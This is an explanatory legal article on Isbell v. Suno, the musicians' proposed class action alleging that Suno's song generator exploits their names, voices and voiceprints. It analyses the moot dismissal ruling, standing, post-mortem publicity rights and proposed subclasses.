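# Isbell v. Suno: the musicians' class action over AI voiceprints and likenesses

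## Suno, the musicians and what the suit claims

In *Isbell v. Suno*, a group of musicians are suing Suno, whose software generates songs on request, accusing it of exploiting their names, voices and identities without consent. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed the suit in the federal court in Boston on 31 August 2026. On 24 November an amended complaint raised the number of plaintiffs to 20, including The Chicks, and the next day, in light of that filing, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

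A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. In it, the plaintiffs state what they believe happened, which laws they think the defendant broke and what they want from the court. They have not yet proved their claims. A defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the suit early because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true, or because the court has no power to hear the case. According to the available reports, Kelley's denial was procedural and left open whether the musicians' claims are sound.

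The case is also a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others. The plaintiffs say Suno took the identities of millions of musicians, but those other musicians are not part of the case until Judge Kelley certifies a class.

### What Suno sells

Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A customer types a request into a text box, presses "Create" and gets a song. The customer can also supply lyrics, upload audio or ask for an instrumental. The song comes with a title, a short written description of the music and a cover picture. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, treat all of this as the product and argue that the picture and description help to evoke a particular musician even where the singing falls short of the original.

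Suno has a free plan and two paid ones, Pro and Premier. Subscribers get extra tools for steering a song with audio, and Suno purports to give them the right to download their songs and use them commercially. At the time of the first complaint, a prompt on the free plan produced two songs from an older model, v4.5, and two excerpts from the newer v5.5, whose full versions were only for subscribers. Publicity laws concern commercial use, and the musicians argue that even a free song is commercial because it serves to sell the subscription.

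Suno released v5 in September 2025, v5.5 in March 2026 and v6 in September 2026. The first complaint came before v6, so the musicians' original tests were all of earlier versions.

Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, and said in February that it had passed 2 million paid subscribers, according to the trade outlet Music Business Worldwide. The plaintiffs cite *Billboard* for the company's projection of $1 billion in revenue by 2028. They allege that investors are paying for access to what Suno extracted from musicians. They don't estimate how many customers type in a musician's name, and that share could matter a great deal if a court had to determine which of Suno's profits came from the disputed conduct.

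### The four musicians who began the case

Isbell grew up near Muscle Shoals, Alabama, a town famous for its recording studios, and now lives in Tennessee. He played in the band Drive-By Truckers and has won six Grammys since his 2013 album *Southeastern*. David Lowery, who lives in Georgia, is the lead singer of Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker. In December 2015 he filed a class action against Spotify, seeking up to $150 million over unpaid mechanical royalties, which songwriters earn when someone reproduces their songs. Guy Forsyth is a blues musician from Texas. Eduardo Calle, a saxophonist in Florida, has played on more than 1,700 albums, including records by Frank Sinatra and Gloria Estefan.

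Calle is an interesting choice of plaintiff because he is a saxophonist. Fans know Isbell by his voice, but most people who have heard Calle's tone and phrasing on someone else's record could not name him. The plaintiffs contend that an instrumentalist's recognisable musical persona identifies a person just as a voice does. They also argue that relative obscurity is no defence, since Suno would have had no use for a name that had no effect on its model. If the court agrees, the suit will cover session players and composers as well as stars; otherwise, the class could shrink considerably.

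The four original plaintiffs live in four different states, but they also sued under the laws of ten other states and Puerto Rico. Suno challenged that mismatch in its motion to dismiss, and the addition of 16 new plaintiffs partly fixes it.

### Seventeen counts and no copyright claim

The first complaint, case number 1:26-cv-14005, is 84 pages long and contains 17 counts, or separate legal claims. Sixteen invoke the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice, likeness or other identifying traits. These sixteen counts cover fifteen jurisdictions: Illinois, California, New York, Tennessee, Florida, Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Washington, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Michigan, Georgia, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. New York accounts for two counts because different sections of its Civil Rights Law protect the living and the dead.

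New York passed the first such law in 1903. Illinois has one of the broader modern ones, which lets people decide whether and how others may use their identity commercially. It defines identity as any attribute by which an ordinary viewer or listener recognises the person, and lists name and voice among the examples. A plaintiff must show that the defendant appropriated their identity for a commercial purpose without written consent.

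Other states' laws differ in scope. Pennsylvania's statute covers a "substantially similar imitation" of a voice. The passage of Florida's statute that the plaintiffs quote covers a person's name, portrait, photograph or other likeness, but does not mention voice. The plaintiffs describe the Massachusetts law only as protecting against the use of someone's name. Suno could therefore win in one state and lose in another on the same facts, which is one reason the plaintiffs divide their proposed class into subclasses by state.

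Under each of these laws, the musicians make the same two accusations. One concerns Suno's output. When a user enters a name prompt, which consists only of a musician's or band's name, Suno responds with a song, a description and a picture that evoke that musician. In their first example, the plaintiffs typed "jason isbell" into v5 and got a track titled "Paper Bell", which Suno described as "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar", along with a picture of a paper bell in front of a church and trees. They say the vocals imitated Isbell's clear voice and country twang.

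The other accusation concerns training, the earlier stage at which Suno built its models from an enormous collection of recordings. The musicians allege that Suno extracted the traits that make each performer recognisable and stored them in the model, and that this is a violation whatever a user later types. If Suno blocked every musician's name, the accusation about name prompts would cover only the past, but the one about training would still apply to every model in service.

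The remaining count is brought under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires a company to get informed written consent before it collects a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker or singer. For this count, the musicians do not need to show that any song sounds like a particular singer. They argue that Suno violated the act once it had measured and stored a singer's voice, before it sold a subscription or answered a prompt. The count covers only living musicians who reside in Illinois, and none of the original four musicians lives there.

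The musicians ask for damages under the various state laws, any profits Suno made from the alleged conduct, punitive damages where a state allows them, and their legal costs. They name no total and say only that more than $5 million is at stake. A class action must exceed that amount to come before a federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which lets the musicians bring their state-law claims to federal court in Boston.

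They also want an injunction, a court order that would bar Suno from capturing, storing or commercially exploiting musicians' voices, names and identifying attributes, or simulations of them, without consent. This may be the larger threat to the company because, under the plaintiffs' theory, the trained model itself holds the identities. If a judge accepted that theory and banned Suno from storing them, the order might in effect require it to retrain or withdraw its models.

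### Why performers can sue over recordings they do not own

Many musicians sell the rights in their recordings, usually to a record label. If Suno copied such a recording without permission, the copyright claim belongs to the label, and the singer may have no say in whether to sue or on what terms to settle. But the right of publicity attaches to the person, so a singer who has sold the rights in every recording still holds it unless they have licensed it separately, as musicians typically do for merchandise.

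Isbell and the other plaintiffs base their whole case on the argument that copyright protects one fixed performance, whereas Suno took the timbre and phrasing by which listeners recognise a musician, which run through all of that musician's performances and are not contained in any single recording. They say their claims would be the same even if every song in the training data were free of copyright or Suno had a licence for each one. They also disclaim any ownership of a genre or style, so nobody, human or machine, would need their permission to make country music or blues.

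By leaving copyright out, the musicians avoid having to prove that any output copies a particular song. They also avoid fair use, the copyright exception for certain unlicensed copying, on which Suno relies elsewhere. But they have to persuade a court that their claims concern something other than the copying of recordings, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that cover the same ground. Suno's lawyers say that these claims do. In its motion to dismiss, the company warned of "a shadow state law IP regime" alongside copyright, according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). Suno also argued that the First Amendment protects the use of a musician's name as shorthand for a sound, and that its software in any case turns such names into general descriptions of style before they reach the model.

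### The copyright suits by Universal and Sony

Universal and Sony, two of the three major record companies, are also suing Suno in the same federal court, but over whether it could lawfully train on recordings they own. Their first case, from June 2024, covers 560 recordings. They accuse Suno of downloading their music from YouTube to train its models, and Suno pleads fair use. On 18 September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, after the judge had said that those works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright litigation. In that suit they also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. In its formal answer of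 20 October, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Most recently, on 30 October, Suno asked Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV to pause the second suit until he has decided the fair-use question in the first, and Saylor gave the parties in the first case until 22 June 2027 to file dispositive motions, which can end a case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use before the middle of 2027 therefore looks unlikely. Such a ruling would not settle the musicians' case, because a court could find the training lawful under copyright and still have to decide whether Suno misused anyone's identity.

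Suno also faces copyright claims from independent artists, Round Hill and European collecting societies including GEMA and Koda, according to Music Business Worldwide. The case most similar to Isbell's is in Illinois, where independent musicians led by the songwriter David Woulard brought biometric privacy and right-of-publicity claims in October 2025. They also claimed copyright infringement, which Isbell and Lowery did not.

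### Timeline of the case

The musicians' own suit has moved quickly so far, with less than three months between the first complaint and Kelley's order.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 August | Isbell, Lowery, Forsyth and Calle file the first complaint in Boston. |
| September | Suno releases v6, which it says it trained only on licensed music. |
| 3 November | Suno files its motion to dismiss. |
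| 24 November | The amended complaint, with 20 named plaintiffs and new allegations about v6, replaces the first. |
| 25 November | Judge Kelley denies the motion to dismiss, the latest reported entry on the docket. |

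## What the judge's denial decided

As far as the reporting shows, Judge Kelley denied Suno's motion as moot on 25 November and did not assess the musicians' claims. The motion was moot because what it challenged was no longer at issue, which left her nothing to decide about it.

The phrase "in light of the new filing" is Houghton's, not the judge's. According to the Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발*, the trade outlet Digital Music News had early word of the order and reported that Kelley specifically mentioned the amended complaint in it. 송 added on 26 November that the court had not yet released the full text. Neither journalist quotes the words "as moot", so it is an inference that Kelley denied the motion on that ground, but the timing strongly supports it. Kelley ruled one day after the musicians filed the amended complaint, which added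 16 plaintiffs and new allegations about v6, and Suno had not yet had any real chance to respond.

Federal judges routinely write orders like this, often in a sentence or two. In May 2026 Judge R. Brooke Jackson (2026) found a motion to dismiss moot in an unrelated case for a single reason, that "[t]he amended complaint has been superseded by a second amended complaint." In another case, the plaintiff amended two weeks after the defendants moved to dismiss, and Judge Jennifer Dorsey, in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss as Moot in Light of Amended Complaint*, disposed of the motions in much the same words that Houghton uses for Kelley's order. Kelley (2025) also used the formula in April 2025, in a short electronic order denying "as moot" a request to postpone deadlines in three related cases.

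### Why the motion lost its target

Suno's motion to dismiss, filed on 3 November, challenged the first complaint, which had four plaintiffs and included tests of models older than v6. The musicians amended that complaint instead of defending it, as the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allowed.

*Rule 15. Amended and Supplemental Pleadings* allows a plaintiff to amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant serves a motion to dismiss. The musicians filed their amended complaint on the last day, 24 November. A day later, they would have needed Suno's written consent or the judge's permission.

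Judges are supposed to give leave freely, but they can refuse it. In the record labels' first case against Suno, Universal and Sony needed leave for two changes. On 18 August 2026 Judge Saylor let them add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's technology for preventing downloads, but he would not let them add 61,026 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The musicians used an amendment that didn't need leave, so they quintupled the number of plaintiffs without giving Suno or Kelley a chance to object first.

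The musicians' amended complaint entirely replaced the first one, so some of Suno's arguments no longer fit the case. For instance, Suno had pointed out that none of the four original plaintiffs was the heir of a dead musician, but two of the new plaintiffs are. If Kelley had ruled on that argument, she would have decided whether four people could bring a suit that now has 20 plaintiffs.

A judge can instead apply the old motion to an amended complaint that plainly has the same defect, which spares both sides another round of briefs. Kelley could have done this with some of Suno's arguments, because copyright preemption and the First Amendment raise the same problems whoever the plaintiffs are. But to reject those arguments on 25 November, she would have had to settle several contested points of law overnight, and nothing in the reports suggests that she did.

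The denial also covered Suno's fallback request. According to 송, the company had asked Kelley either to dismiss the BIPA claim or to pause it until David Woulard's earlier case in Illinois is over. Because Kelley denied the motion as moot, Suno can repeat that request and its other arguments against the new complaint.

### Reports that read too much into the order

Kelley's order is no evidence of how strong the musicians' claims are. The musicians kept the case alive themselves by amending their complaint, and Kelley would presumably have issued the same order if their claims had been hopeless. Several headlines nonetheless made the order sound like a victory for them. Houghton's article has the subheading "judge rejects dismissal", and its ending goes further than the order supports, crediting Kelley with "keeping the case alive" and warning that AI companies face a fast-growing legal risk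 from prompts that use musicians' names.

Houghton also writes that the new plaintiffs overcome Suno's objections about standing. That may well be true for some of the claims, but no judge has yet ruled that it is.

송 writes in the headline that Suno's bid for dismissal also failed, which is literally true but easy to misread. In the article, 송 concludes more carefully that the only thing confirmed for now is that the suit continues. Klein's 4 November description of the case as moving toward a ruling is out of date because the amendment has since postponed that ruling.

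### What a ruling on the claims looks like

Three months before Kelley's order, another judge in the same court did rule on whether a complaint against Suno was good enough to proceed, in *Justice v. Suno*. Country musician Tony Justice and his label, 5th Wheel Records, filed that proposed class action for independent artists in June 2025. The suit is mostly about copyright, but its early history closely resembles that of the Isbell case.

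| Step | *Justice v. Suno* | *Isbell v. Suno* |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians sue | June 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Suno moves to dismiss | 18 August 2025 | 3 November 2026 |
| Musicians amend | 22 September 2025 | 24 November 2026 |
| Suno responds | New motion, 27 October 2025 | Due about 8 December 2026 |
| Judge rules on the claims | 20 August 2026 | Not yet |

Justice's lawyers amended the complaint five weeks after Suno's first motion, too late to do so without permission, but Suno consented. The *First Amended Complaint* by Justice, 5th Wheel Records and My Heartland Publishing (2025) expanded the case from two counts to four. In its new motion, Suno (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had added 369 paragraphs and still not identified one song from its model that infringed their works. It asked the judge to dismiss three counts, but not the fourth, which accuses it of copying recordings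 to train its model.

Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, began with the test from two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), which require a complaint to state a claim that is "plausible on its face". The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, even if they seem doubtful, and draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the claim will probably succeed, but needs "more than a sheer possibility that a defendant has acted unlawfully". The complaint must also include facts to support each element of the claim, so a musician can't just assert that Suno misappropriated an identity.

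In the Isbell case, Kelley would accept that someone typed "jason isbell" and got "Paper Bell" back. She would ask whether someone could reasonably infer from the alleged facts that Suno used Isbell's identity in a way that the relevant state's law forbids. She would not decide whether the singer on the track sounds like him.

#### The songs nobody could point to

The hardest question for Saylor concerned Suno's output. Justice and his co-plaintiffs claimed that Suno had generated songs substantially similar to theirs, which would infringe their exclusive right to make derivative works (new works based on existing ones). They did not identify any such song, but they offered roughly 100 examples of outputs that copied or resembled other people's songs. They also cited remarks by Suno's chief executive that, they said, showed the model could already replicate real artists' vocals and songs.

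Suno argued that this could not be enough, because its tool was open to the public and the plaintiffs had had ten weeks since the first motion to find an infringing song with it. Saylor disagreed. He wrote that putting the two songs side by side is the most straightforward way to plead similarity, but that there is "no categorical requirement" to do so. If Suno had built a model to mirror the songs it trained on, and the model had demonstrably mirrored other people's songs, he found it plausible that the model had mirrored Justice's too. Whether the plaintiffs could prove it was "a question for another day". As for the ten weeks, he noted that what the plaintiffs can generate now is a separate issue from what Suno may have generated with the tool in the past.

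Suno had also relied on earlier AI cases in which judges dismissed similar claims. Saylor noted that the judge in one of them, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, later let the claim proceed. In that case, visual artists sued the developer of an image generator. After the dismissal, they amended their complaint, adding, among other things, examples in which their own names, used as prompts, produced pictures that mimicked aspects of their work without infringing it. The judge allowed the amended claim partly because the works were allegedly used to train the models and also "invoked in their operation."

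This is encouraging for Isbell and the others, who have tested several of the plaintiffs' names and described the results. They have given the court more factual support than Justice did. But Saylor and the *Andersen* judge both applied copyright law, and a judge who finds it plausible that Suno's model imitates musicians may still conclude that the right of publicity doesn't cover the imitation. Saylor's ruling also doesn't bind Kelley, because judges of the same district court may disagree with each other.

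#### YouTube's cipher and the Tennessee count

Saylor also let proceed the claim that Suno violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by getting around YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that impedes downloading. The relevant section forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work. Suno argued that the cipher controls copying rather than access, since anyone can watch a YouTube video, and that the section doesn't forbid circumventing copy controls. Saylor had dealt with the same argument two days earlier in the labels' case. He found the claim plausible and said that a final answer would require evidence about how the cipher and Suno's tools work.

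The only count Saylor dismissed was brought under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act. In their brief opposing Suno's motion, the plaintiffs said they had cited the statute by mistake and had meant to claim unfair competition under Tennessee's common law, the law that judges make case by case. Saylor replied that "an opposition to a motion to dismiss is not a proper vehicle" for rewriting a complaint. He dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had not defended it as written.

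That count was also the closest in the case to Isbell's claims. Suno understood it as partly accusing the company of generating songs that misappropriated the plaintiffs' "brands" and identifiers. Suno replied that the Tennessee statute offers no such claim, and that federal copyright law would preempt a complaint about training on their songs. Saylor did not rule on those arguments, so *Justice* gives Kelley almost no guidance on copyright preemption, which may decide much of the Isbell case.

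Saylor's order still had a large practical effect. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno* reported that he had cleared the disputed claims for discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and data from the other. Headlines about Kelley's order were almost the same, but Suno has not yet had an argument in Isbell's case, as it had and lost in *Justice*.

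### What Suno can do next

Suno has 14 days from service of the amended complaint to respond, until about 8 December, unless the court orders otherwise. As of 30 November, no new motion, answer or extension had been reported. An extension would be unsurprising, because Suno filed its new motion in *Justice* 35 days after the amendment. The same interval here would end on 29 December.

Suno could respond with an answer, in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation and sets out its defences. Suno (2026) did this in September after the labels amended their complaint. Another motion had little point then, because Saylor had already found the labels' new claim plausible when he let them add it. No judge has yet considered Suno's arguments against Isbell, so the company has good reason to raise them again.

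A new motion would probably rely less on standing and more on copyright preemption and the First Amendment. Kelley must assume the musicians' facts are true, but that doesn't help them much on those points, because Suno can accept every fact for the sake of argument and still say that federal law bars the claim. Suno's other main defence is that its current software turns a musician's name into a general description of musical characteristics. That defence is harder to win on early because it is a factual claim about how the product works, and wherever it conflicts with the complaint, Kelley would have to accept the musicians' version until there is evidence.

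Kelley could also dismiss some claims and let others proceed. Saylor ruled on each count separately, and the musicians' state-law claims differ enough that she could reach different results on them. The timing is hard to predict. Saylor ruled almost ten months after Suno's second motion, and at that pace Kelley would rule in the autumn of 2027.

If Kelley dismissed some or all of the claims, the musicians could try to repair them, as the artists in *Andersen* did. But they have used their one free amendment, so they would need Suno's consent or her leave for another. Suno would probably oppose them as it did Justice's plaintiffs. After those plaintiffs rewrote their complaint once, the company told Saylor that they had had their second bite at the apple and "should not be allowed a third".

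## Who may sue: the sixteen new plaintiffs and the proposed class

The amended complaint added 14 musicians and the widows of two others as plaintiffs. Their home states matter more to the case than their fame, because the original four plaintiffs lived in only four of the 14 states whose laws they invoked.

### The new plaintiffs

Reports of the amendment count The Chicks differently. Houghton writes of "The Chicks and 15 others", which counts the band as one plaintiff. But 송 lists its members, Martie Maguire, Natalie Maines and Emily Strayer, separately and reaches 16 with 13 others. That count fits the law better, because the right of publicity generally belongs to a person rather than a band. This may be why the plaintiffs typed the members' names into v6. "Emily Strayer" produced a song with a rolling banjo, and "Martie Maguire" produced a track that Suno called "Fiddle Dance".

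송 lists ten new home states but ties only Ike Reilly to one of them, Illinois. The table therefore matches the other musicians to states by where they are publicly known to live or work. Andrew Choi and Laurel Massé are the hardest to place, and one of them is probably the basis for the New Jersey claim. For each of the two widows, the relevant state is where her husband had his permanent home when he died.

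| New plaintiff | Known for | Likely home state | Law supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike Reilly | Rock singer-songwriter | Illinois | Illinois publicity act and BIPA |
| Natalie Maines | Lead singer of The Chicks | California | California common law |
| David Longstreth | Founder of Dirty Projectors | California | California common law |
| Martie Maguire | Fiddler in The Chicks | Texas | Texas common law |
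| Emily Strayer | Banjo player in The Chicks | Texas | Texas common law |
| Carl Craig | Detroit techno producer | Michigan | Michigan common law |
| Lydia Loveless | Country and rock singer | Ohio | Ohio statute and common law |
| William Pollak | Soul singer, as Billy Price | Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania statute and common law |
| Phil Elverum | Mount Eerie | Washington | Washington statute |
| Ezra Furman | Singer-songwriter | Massachusetts | Massachusetts statute |
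| Kealiʻi Reichel | Hawaiian singer | Hawaii | Hawaii statute |
| Franz Nicolay | Accordionist and keyboard player | New York | New York law for the living |
| Andrew Choi | Singer-songwriter, as St. Lenox | New York or New Jersey | That state's law |
| Laurel Massé | Founding member of The Manhattan Transfer | New York or New Jersey | That state's law |
| Julia Colón Craig | Widow of salsa bandleader Willie Colón | New York (his) | New York law for the dead |
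| Joyce Moore | Widow of Sam Moore of Sam & Dave | Florida (his) | Florida statute |

If Kelley certifies a class, its members can share in any money the musicians win, whether or not the complaint names them. If she refuses, the 20 named plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims, but everyone else would have to sue separately. Adding 16 plaintiffs would therefore change who gets paid only if there were no class, contrary to what *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno* (Costa, 2026) suggests.

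### Suno's argument about standing

Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered the injury sued over and may claim under the law invoked. In its motion to dismiss, according to 송, Suno said the original plaintiffs had no standing under the laws of states where they did not live. The argument rests on three premises:

1. A class action doesn't enlarge anyone's rights, so for each claim there must be a named plaintiff who could bring it alone.
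2. A state's publicity or biometric law protects the people who live in that state.
3. Isbell lived in Tennessee, Lowery in Georgia, Forsyth in Texas and Calle in Florida.

If all three are true, nobody in the original case could sue under the laws of the other ten states. The worst gap was in Illinois, because the first two counts in the complaint are brought under its publicity act and BIPA. The plaintiffs had tested the names of Chicago musicians such as Buddy Guy and Jon Langford, but neither was a party.

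Suno's objection that none of the four was an heir works the same way, because only an heir or someone else who has acquired the rights can enforce a dead musician's right of publicity.

The third premise comes from the plaintiffs' own complaint. The Supreme Court supported the first in *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), which held that the named plaintiffs in a class action must show that they themselves were injured. The second is more doubtful. New York's statute for the living covers the use of a person's name or voice "within" the state, so Isbell and his co-plaintiffs proposed a New York subclass of all living musicians whose names work as prompts there, wherever they live. They defined the Puerto Rico subclass similarly. On that reading, Isbell could have sued under both laws while living in Tennessee. Suno can reply that courts often apply the law of the musician's home state because they treat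 the right of publicity as personal property.

### What the new plaintiffs fix

For living musicians, the new plaintiffs almost completely answer Suno's standing challenge. Each of the 14 states now appears to have a resident plaintiff, which leaves only Puerto Rico, where the plaintiffs rely on use rather than residence.

Illinois is harder than the others, even with Reilly in the case. The state's supreme court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that a statute with no stated reach beyond Illinois applies only if the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" there, and courts have applied that test to BIPA. According to 송, the amended complaint states that Reilly recorded vocals in Illinois, presumably to help meet this test.

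The musicians also argue that the injury happened in Illinois and that Suno sells subscriptions and answers prompts there. But in explaining why they sued in Boston, they said that Suno directed all the challenged conduct from Massachusetts and carried out a substantial part of it there. Suno is likely to cite that statement against them. The problem is most serious for the BIPA claim, because the musicians say that violation was complete as soon as Suno extracted and stored a voiceprint. If that happened on computers outside Illinois, later sales to Illinois customers would help them less.

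Reilly's arrival also makes the overlap with the earlier Illinois case more obvious. Woulard, Attack the Sound and colleagues (2025, *Complaint*) sued Suno in the federal court for northern Illinois, also on behalf of everyone in a similar position. If both classes included Illinois singers, Reilly could belong to both, and two judges might have to decide the same claim for the same person. Courts try to avoid that, often by letting the earlier case go first, and Suno has already asked to delay the BIPA claim.

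The plaintiffs leave larger gaps for dead musicians. The two widows probably cover New York and Florida, but no plaintiff appears to be an heir of a musician from the other ten states that need one: Illinois, Tennessee, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Washington, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Michigan, Georgia and Hawaii. The California claims don't need an heir because they cover only living musicians.

### A question of standing or of class certification

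Kelley may not need to find a resident plaintiff for every state. When a plaintiff sues under the law of a state where they don't live, federal courts disagree about whether this is an issue of standing, which a judge can decide at the start, or of class certification, which usually comes after the parties have exchanged evidence.

The disagreement arises because "standing" covers two different things. Under the Constitution, a federal court can hear a case only if the defendant caused the plaintiff a real injury. Isbell can allege such an injury if Suno used his identity at all. Whether Illinois law gives him a remedy and whether he is a suitable representative for people in Illinois are separate questions. In *Langan v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York held that once the named plaintiffs have standing to sue the defendant, differences among the other class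 members' state laws are an issue for class certification. Some trial judges still dismiss such claims at the outset.

The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Kelley, took a position close to *Langan* in *In re Asacol Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Drug buyers had sued under the laws of many states, including some where no named plaintiff had bought the drug. The court held that standing did not bar those claims, because the claims were so similar that the plaintiffs had every incentive to argue them properly.

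The original four musicians could cite *Asacol* as a reasonable answer to Suno on publicity law. It would have helped them much less with BIPA, which has no close equivalent in their home states. Texas has a biometric privacy law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Reilly, though far less famous than The Chicks, was therefore probably the most valuable addition.

### Rights after death

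A court can fairly easily determine which state's law governs a living musician's right of publicity and who owns that right. If the musician has died, the court must also determine whether the state recognises the right after death, how long it lasts and who inherited it.

Willie Colón, a trombonist and bandleader born in the Bronx, spent most of his life in and around New York City and died in February 2026. New York law protects the identity of a dead person who had a permanent home in the state and whose identity had commercial value. The law took effect on 29 May 2021 and doesn't cover earlier deaths. The right lasts 40 years after death, so Colón's would expire in February 2066.

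New York treats this right as property. Colón could have transferred it during his lifetime or left it in a will, and without a will it would pass under the state's inheritance rules. Julia Colón Craig is reportedly suing as an heir, so she would have to show that the right, or enough of it, passed to her. New York also requires heirs to register their claim with the state and bars them from suing over uses before registration, so the date of any registration could limit what she can recover.

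Colón died after Suno released v5 in September 2025 but before it released v5.5 and v6, so New York's law covering dead people most clearly fits the two later models. If the training itself was wrongful, as the musicians argue, some of it probably happened while he was alive.

The cut-off date can seem arbitrary. Héctor Lavoe, the singer who made his name in Colón's band, died in New York in 1993. The plaintiffs used his name in one of their first tests and got a salsa song that they say imitates his nasal voice. But his heirs could not join the New York subclass because he died before the cut-off date.

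Sam Moore, the tenor in the soul duo Sam & Dave, died in Coral Gables, Florida, in January 2025. Florida's right also lasts 40 years, in his case until January 2065. Anyone the musician authorised in writing to license his name may enforce it. If there is no such person, the surviving spouse or any surviving child may do so. As his widow, Joyce Moore can therefore enforce the right unless he gave somebody else that authorisation. The plaintiffs tested only Suno models released after his death, which avoids the timing problem in Colón's case.

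Moore's home is less certain. He was born in Miami but lived for years in Arizona, whose law the plaintiffs do not invoke. If Suno could show that Arizona was still his permanent home, he would fall outside the Florida subclass. His widow might then have to rely on Texas or Puerto Rico law, because the plaintiffs' definitions of those subclasses don't require the musician to have lived there.

The limits elsewhere vary widely. Most of those below come from the subclass definitions in Isbell and colleagues, which the amended complaint may have revised. Those for Illinois and New York come from their statutes.

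| Jurisdiction | How long the right lasts after death |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, or longer with continuous commercial use |
| Washington | 10 years, or 75 if the identity had commercial value |
| Puerto Rico | 25 years |
| Pennsylvania | 30 years |
| Florida | 40 years |
| New York | 40 years, for deaths since 29 May 2021 |
| Illinois | 50 years |
| Texas | 50 years |
| Ohio | 60 years |
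| Hawaii | 70 years |
| Massachusetts, New Jersey, Michigan, Georgia | No limit in the definitions |

The plaintiffs set no time limit for the states in the last row, but the right does not necessarily last forever there. The Massachusetts statute does not mention the dead, so Suno could argue that the state recognizes no right after death.

### Who belongs to the class

The plaintiffs propose one class made up of all the subclasses. Membership in every subclass except the BIPA subclass depends mainly on whether Suno accepts, or has accepted, the musician's name as a prompt. Most subclasses also require the musician to live in the subclass's state, or to have lived there at death. The BIPA subclass covers living Illinois musicians whose recordings contained voiceprints that Suno collected without consent, whether or not their names work as prompts.

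The class definition excludes anyone who personally gave Suno written consent, but only within the duration and scope of that consent. A label's deal with Suno doesn't remove a musician from the class unless the musician also signed away their identity rights in writing.

It is not clear what "accepted" means in a test based on prompts, even though anyone can type in a name and see what happens. When the plaintiffs typed "taylor swift", Suno declined to use the name and suggested "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop" instead. When they put a space between each letter, Suno produced a break-up song. Swift is a class member if the spaced-out version counts and possibly not if it doesn't, so Suno's filter could exclude the most famous musicians from the class.

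Obscure musicians raise the opposite difficulty, because a text box will accept almost any words, including the name of a singer whose music Suno never collected. That singer might get a competent folk song back and count as a class member, even though the model has no data on them. Names are also ambiguous, since many musicians share one and others, such as Pollak and Choi, don't perform under their legal names. To test Suno on the rapper Common, the plaintiffs entered his legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, presumably because results for the ordinary word "common" would have been weak evidence.

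The plaintiffs say Suno's records can identify the class members, because they would show whose attributes the company measured and stored. If those records exist, they may identify members more reliably than prompts would. But they would identify the people affected by training, who are not necessarily the people whose names Suno accepts. The plaintiffs could fix this mismatch by defining the class around the training data.

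### Core and issue subclasses

To certify a class, Kelley would have to find that it meets the requirements of Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must have too many members to join individually, the members must share at least one important question, and the named plaintiffs must have typical claims and represent the others fairly. The size of the class will not be an obstacle, since the plaintiffs say millions of musicians are affected.

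Under Rule 23(b)(3), the usual route for damages, the common questions must also predominate over individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Members of such a class receive notice and can opt out. The musicians first ask Kelley to certify every subclass under this rule. If she declines, they propose splitting the subclasses into two groups.

The "core" group consists of the subclasses for Illinois, BIPA, California, Pennsylvania, Washington, New Jersey, Michigan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The musicians say the relevant publicity laws are materially the same because they broadly protect identity, broadly define commercial use and don't require an identity to have had prior commercial value. Kelley would certify these subclasses for damages and an injunction.

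The "issue" group covers living musicians under the laws of New York, Massachusetts, Georgia, Florida, Ohio, Texas and Tennessee, along with dead musicians everywhere. These laws have extra requirements, such as direct promotion in Florida. For this group, the musicians rely on Rule 23(c)(4), which lets a judge certify a class for particular issues only. Kelley or a jury would decide for the whole group whether Suno extracted musicians' attributes without consent and whether copyright law blocks the claims. Individual musicians or smaller groups would then have to prove the rest.

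All four original plaintiffs come from states in the issue group, so before the amendment, the subclasses that the musicians considered easiest to certify had no resident plaintiff. The musicians' answer under *Asacol* depends on the laws being closely parallel, and the lack of resident plaintiffs weakened it. Adding the new plaintiffs was therefore more than a precaution.

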